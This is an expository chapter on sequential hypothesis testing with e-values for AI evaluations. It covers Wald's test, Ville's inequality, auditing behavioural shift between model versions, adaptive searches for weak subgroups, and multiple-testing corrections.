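Even an evaluator who doesn't stop early can end up with an invalid p-value. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes an analyst who plans 10,000 observations, looks at the data after 5,000 and carries on. The final p-value is invalid if the analyst would have stopped after seeing a striking result at the halfway point, and nobody can check from the data whether they would have.

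### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, developed in the 1940s, lets an evaluator check the results after every run. It compares two specific success rates, such as 50% under the null hypothesis and 60% under the alternative. Each success multiplies a running likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio reaches 20, stops without rejecting it if the ratio falls to 0.05, and otherwise continues testing. Both error probabilities are then at most 5%.

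In simulations in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, Wald's test needed an average of 138 runs when the true rate was 50% and 139 when it was 60%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 280. Wald's test needed an average of 76 runs at a true rate of 65%, but 235 at 55%, where the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply Wald's test to claims that a dangerous capability is absent. They find the test needs up to 40% fewer runs on average than a fixed-size test when the capability is absent.

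Suppose the null hypothesis is a success rate of 1% or more and the alternative is 0.1%. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99 = 1.0091, so 332 straight failures take it past 20. One success divides the ratio by ten and raises the total needed to 587 runs. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test needs about 445 runs on average. The earlier fixed plan that allowed two successes took 628 runs and cleared a system with that rate 97% of the time.

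The sequential test saves trials compared with a fixed plan that tolerates some successes, but it takes slightly more than the plan that requires 299 straight failures. No valid test could take fewer than 299, because a system with a 1% success rate fails 298 times in a row just over 5% of the time. Unlike the 299-failure plan, the sequential test lets the evaluator continue after a success without breaking the guarantee.

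The evaluator still needs to set a maximum number of runs or a lower limit on the ratio at which to give up. If the true success rate is between about 0.4% and 1%, the ratio tends to shrink, and the test may never clear the system even though its rate is below the threshold.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Wald's likelihood ratio is an *e-process*, a running statistic whose value is an e-value whenever the evaluator stops, provided the decision to stop uses only the results so far. The ratio has this property because each new result multiplies it by a factor whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whatever the earlier results were. Stopping is the same as multiplying by 1 from then on, so no stopping rule can raise the ratio's expected value above 1.

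*Ville's inequality* turns this into a test. If E₁, E₂, … is an e-process and the null hypothesis is true, then

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

Suppose an evaluator stops the first time the statistic reaches 1/α. The value at that moment is an e-value, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/α with probability at most α if the null hypothesis is true. At α = 0.05, the evaluator can check after every run and reject as soon as the statistic reaches 20. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how vision-language models read price charts, points out that the same guarantee holds when the evaluator stops because the budget ran out.

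The capital in the earlier betting test is also an e-process, as long as each score's expected value, given the earlier scores, is at most the hypothesised mean. But a sequence can have a valid e-value at every sample size without being an e-process. This happens if an evaluator splits the data afresh after every run and recalculates the split likelihood ratio, and stopping at a high value then breaks the guarantee.

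### Universal inference, one run at a time

Universal inference has a sequential form that doesn't need a split. The evaluator scores each run against an estimate made from the earlier runs:

Eₜ = [q̂₀(X₁) × q̂₁(X₂) × … × q̂ₜ₋₁(Xₜ)] / [p̂ₜ(X₁) × p̂ₜ(X₂) × … × p̂ₜ(Xₜ)].

Here q̂ᵢ₋₁ is the alternative fitted to the first i − 1 runs, and p̂ₜ is the null distribution that best fits all t runs. Each new run adds one factor to the numerator, but the evaluator has to refit p̂ₜ in the denominator to all the runs.

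As in the split test, replacing p̂ₜ with the true null distribution p* can only make the ratio larger, so

Eₜ ≤ ∏ q̂ᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ)/p*(Xᵢ).

Once we know the first i − 1 results, q̂ᵢ₋₁ is a fixed distribution, so the next factor on the right has an expected value of at most 1. The right-hand side is therefore an e-process, and since Eₜ never exceeds it, Eₜ is also an e-process.

For a success rate, the evaluator can use the smoothed estimate from earlier, (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k successes in n runs. If the null hypothesis is a rate of 50% or less, the first run contributes a factor of 1, because the initial estimate is also 50%. If that run succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3. A second success then multiplies the e-value by 2/3 divided by 1/2, or 4/3. The e-value is 16 after seven straight successes and 28 after eight, which is enough to reject.

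In the earlier example with 31 successes in 40 runs, this method gives an e-value of 98 whatever the order of the results, compared with 26.4 from cross-fitting. It uses every run both to test the null hypothesis and to improve the estimate for later runs. (With this particular estimate, the calculation is algebraically the same as averaging over all success rates, which also gave 98.)

### Continuing after an inconclusive result

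An evaluator with a promising but inconclusive e-value can collect more data and multiply the first e-value by a new one from that data. A different evaluator can also do this, even if the first result was their reason for continuing.

Statisticians who design clinical trials developed similar methods more than 30 years ago. Brannath and Fischer (2026) prove in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that the two approaches are formally equivalent. An evaluator can therefore finish with an ordinary fixed-size test on fresh data, at a level equal to α times the current e-value.

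For example, the earlier betting test with λ = 1 gave an e-value of 13.7 for 15 successes in 20 runs. Since 0.05 × 13.7 = 0.68, the evaluator can run an exact test on fresh runs at a level of 68%. With ten fresh runs, five successes are enough to reject, because a system with a 50% success rate has a 62% chance of getting at least five. The evaluator has to fix the number of fresh runs beforehand, and if fewer than five succeed, the test ends without a rejection.

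### Detecting a change between model versions

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used betting to check whether an update had changed a model's behaviour. The old and new versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Let b be the old version's score on a prompt and b′ the new version's. The test multiplies its capital by

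[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε.

φ is a small neural network, trained on earlier prompts to make the capital grow. Its outputs stay strictly between −½ and ½, so the capital can't become negative. ε is the amount of change the evaluator will tolerate. If no function of this kind has an average that differs by more than ε between the two versions, the numerator's expected value is at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε ≤ e^ε, the whole factor's expected value is at most 1. The test can also detect changes that leave the average toxicity the same, because φ can pick up other differences between the score distributions.

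In one experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change almost 80% of the time even in the Llama 3 versions closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts to detect changes in more heavily altered versions.

When Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. They ran only 24 trials per model, so each model had at most one false positive. Even zero false positives in 24 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, so the proof is much better evidence of validity than the experiment.

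### Searching for a system's weak spots

Many audits look for the worst failures instead of measuring average performance. The auditor tries some cases, notices where the system struggles and tests more cases like those. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply universal inference to this process. (This is a different group from the one that studied repeated runs on LeetCode problems.) They test two null hypotheses at once:

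- The *model's null hypothesis* is that the system has a success rate of at least q on every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of all cases. Their experiments use ε = 5%.
- The *auditor's null hypothesis* is that the auditor's strategy will find a failing subgroup within a budget of m cases, so that every subgroup it picks from case m onwards has a success rate below q.

Rejecting the model's null hypothesis means the system has a weak spot, and rejecting the auditor's means it has passed this particular audit.

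At each step, the auditor picks a subgroup based on past results, draws a random case from it and scores the answer. The simplest statistic for testing the model's null hypothesis is the product of the likelihood ratios for a success rate of q − δ against q. If q is 85% and δ is 25 percentage points, each failure multiplies the statistic by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 and each success multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. After four failures in six cases, the statistic is about 25 and the test rejects the null hypothesis.

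A second version replaces q − δ with an estimate based on earlier scores, as in sequential universal inference. Zhou and colleagues also modify both versions to allow for the time an auditor needs to find a weak spot, since successes before then shrink the statistic. The modified versions divide the initial capital among many possible starting points and add up the results. This is valid because a weighted sum of e-processes is an e-process if the weights add up to at most 1.

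#### Why the auditor's claim has to wait

Zhou and colleagues prove that no test of the auditor's null hypothesis can be useful before case m. The argument compares two auditors. The first never finds a failing subgroup. The second makes the same choices up to case m − 1, but finds a failing subgroup at case m and stays with it. The auditor's null hypothesis is false for the first and true for the second, but their data have the same distribution before case m, so any test rejects equally often for both. If its false positive rate is at most 5%, its power is also at most 5%.

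The test therefore starts at case m and uses likelihood ratios for a success rate *above* q. With q = 85%, passing takes at least 19 more cases, because a system with a success rate just below 85% would succeed on 18 in a row about 5.4% of the time.

Evaluators can run both tests at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing, because at most one of the two null hypotheses can be true, and only a true null hypothesis can be wrongly rejected. If the model's null hypothesis is true, there is no failing subgroup to find, so the auditor's null hypothesis is false.

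#### What the experiments found

The first experiment used 448 questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Zhou and colleagues simulated right and wrong answers instead of testing an AI system, and they made chemistry a weak spot at three levels of severity. Chemistry accuracy was 25–40% at the most severe level and 60–77% at the mildest, while accuracy in biology and physics was at or above the 85% threshold. The auditor wasn't given the subject of any question. It used a neural network to predict accuracy from the text, retrained it after every answer, and could score up to 250 questions. The budget m was 40, and they simulated each setting 100 times.

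Among the adaptive methods, the one with both refinements (estimated success rates and multiple starting points) found the weak spot most often. An auditor given the weak spot's location in advance needed only about 15 to 25 questions. The adaptive auditors clearly outperformed two auditors with fixed sampling plans, one that sampled evenly across subjects and one that relied on a model trained beforehand.

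Those two weaker auditors often let the system pass even though it had a weak spot. This is not a statistical error, because when the auditor misses a failing subgroup, both null hypotheses are false and rejecting the auditor's is correct. But a reader who sees "passed the audit" could easily conclude that the system has no weak spots.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, if the auditor is certain to find any failing subgroup eventually. The proof gives no guarantee for any fixed budget, such as 40 cases. An auditor could get some evidence of how well it finds failures by first running the same strategy on systems with known weak spots.

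The second experiment used a real language model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, for 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline's labels matched theirs 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% by category, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor could check up to 400 comparisons, starting with 20 chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues repeated the audit 40 times.

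The method with both refinements again had the most power and needed the fewest comparisons, except for an auditor told in advance which categories were weak. Its auditor learned from the text alone to sample the weak categories more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84). Each category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons, and a failing subgroup must make up at least 5%, so a weak category counts as one only in combination with others.

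#### Random draws within a subgroup

The guarantee for the model's null hypothesis requires evaluators to draw cases at random within each subgroup. Suppose a system fails on 0.5% of all cases. Its success rate is at least 90% on any subgroup that makes up 5% of cases, so the model's null hypothesis is true for q = 85%. An auditor who hand-picks the failing cases would see only failures, and the test would reject this true hypothesis.

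Many human red-teamers choose individual prompts in this way. Their findings can show that failures exist, but not that they affect a sizeable subgroup. Auditors who write their own test cases have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues say their results apply only to the mix of cases they generate, which may differ from real use.

### Which kinds of dependence are allowed

With all these methods, the evaluator can use past results in any way to pick the next subgroup, change the size of a bet, switch strategies or stop, without writing down a rule beforehand. The evaluator has to make each choice before seeing the next score, so dropping a run after seeing that it failed is not allowed.

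The methods are not guaranteed to be valid when the scores themselves depend on one another in ways the evaluator hasn't modelled. Suppose a system passes either all eight variants of a template or none, each with probability one half. The betting test with λ = 1 reaches 1.5⁸ = 25.6 after eight passes. If the evaluator starts with one template's eight variants, the test wrongly rejects the hypothesis that the pass rate is at most 50% at least half the time. After the first pass, the other seven passes are certain, so each later factor has an expected value of 1.5 instead of 1. Shuffling the tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The evaluator should instead make one bet per template and stop only between templates.

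Similar links could matter in the clinical audit. Zhou and colleagues assume that scores are independent once the cases are known, but a badly written note may cause errors in many categories. If the audit is used to make a claim about future notes, an auditor who sees one error and then checks another category of the same note may be exploiting that link.

To compare models on a fixed benchmark, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, group linked scores, such as those for the turns of one dialogue, into blocks. They check the results only after every model has completed the whole benchmark. They make the bet on each block proportional to the block's size. Otherwise, an evaluator could bet heavily on the blocks that suit model A and wrongly conclude that A is better overall. If all scores in a pass through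 the benchmark may be linked, the whole pass counts as one block.

With ten models on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, this method settled 41 of the 45 pairwise comparisons after two passes. The conclusions apply only to that benchmark, and the passes must be independent. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds don't guarantee independence if the runs share a cache or the provider's servers keep information between runs.

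### Choosing cases to estimate an average

An audit that seeks out hard cases can't estimate average performance directly, but it can correct for its choices if it knows the probability of each one. *CELEUS* (2026) starts with a cheap prediction of the score for every case in a pool of N. It then picks a case at random, with higher probabilities for cases where the prediction is likely to be wrong. If a case had probability π of being picked, the method adds

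(actual score − predicted score) / (Nπ)

to the average of the known and predicted scores. Cases with a high chance of being picked get less weight, so the estimate is correct on average and can feed a betting test.

In experiments, *CELEUS* reached a target precision with 54–62% fewer scored cases than other methods. It needs the model's answers to every case in the pool, so it mainly reduces grading. An interval for the population the pool came from has to be wider than one for the pool itself. With a pool of 1,000 pass/fail cases, this adds 4.7 percentage points on each side if the evaluator reserves half of a 5% error allowance for the error from sampling the pool.

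The UK AI Security Institute's tool optstop instead stops an evaluation when a Bayesian credible interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs each, it would have saved 57–97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results do not show that a test performed after stopping would keep its false positive rate.

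Stopping at a given precision can be risky for rare capabilities, because a string of failures makes the interval narrow. With a uniform prior, a 97% interval is less than five points wide after 81 straight failures, and a system with a 1% success rate has a 44% chance of failing that many times in a row. For estimates below 1%, optstop multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target. In this example, that would raise the required number of straight failures to more than 400, and the system's chance of reaching it would fall to about 1.5%. Pilditch's nine trials didn't use this safeguard, since the lowest success rate was about 5%, but he tested it separately.

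### Testing several claims

Testing several claims also raises the chance of a false positive, even without peeking. The Bonferroni correction tests each of m claims at level α/m. This keeps the probability of at least one false positive at or below α, however the tests depend on one another, because that probability is no more than the sum of the tests' separate false positive probabilities.

The same correction works for sequential tests. For ten separate absence claims, each e-process has to reach 200 instead of 20. In the earlier example, this takes 586 straight failures per capability instead of 332.

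*Holm's method* improves on Bonferroni and is also valid under any dependence between the tests. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cut-off. With α = 0.05 and p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20, Bonferroni rejects only the first null hypothesis, because its cut-off is 0.0167. Holm also rejects the second, because 0.02 is below 0.025.

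Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a correction based on *Simes's test*. This test sorts the p-values and rejects the hypothesis that *all* m null hypotheses are true if, for at least one k, the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m. With α = 0.05, it rejects that hypothesis for p-values of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.045 because the third is below 0.05, although Bonferroni and Holm would reject nothing.

Simes's test alone is poorly suited to safety claims. If each null hypothesis is that a dangerous capability is present, rejecting them jointly shows only that at least one capability is absent. *Hochberg's method* uses Simes's test to support separate claims. It compares the largest p-value with α, the next largest with α/2, and so on, until it finds one at or below its threshold. It then rejects the null hypothesis for that p-value and all those with smaller p-values. In the example, it rejects all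 three.

Both methods require the p-values to be independent or positively dependent, which roughly means that a small p-value for one claim never makes large ones more likely for the others. Positive dependence is plausible when a lenient grader raises a system's scores on every test. It fails on a leaderboard that tests "A beats B" and "B beats C", because a lucky run for B raises the first p-value and lowers the second. Ordinary negative correlations usually add few false positives, but in the worst case the false positive rate of Simes's test is α × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which at the 5% level is 7.5% for two claims and 14.6% for ten. Multiplying the Simes p-value by that sum keeps the rate at or below α and gives Hommel's rule from the previous section.

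Gao and colleagues use a version of Holm's method for e-values that is valid however the e-values depend on one another and lets evaluators check the results after every pass. The cut-off starts at 1/α and, for each e-value below 1/α, rises by the difference. At the 5% level, 1/α is 20. If the e-values are 50, 30 and 5, the 5 raises the cut-off by 15 to 35, so the method supports only the first claim.
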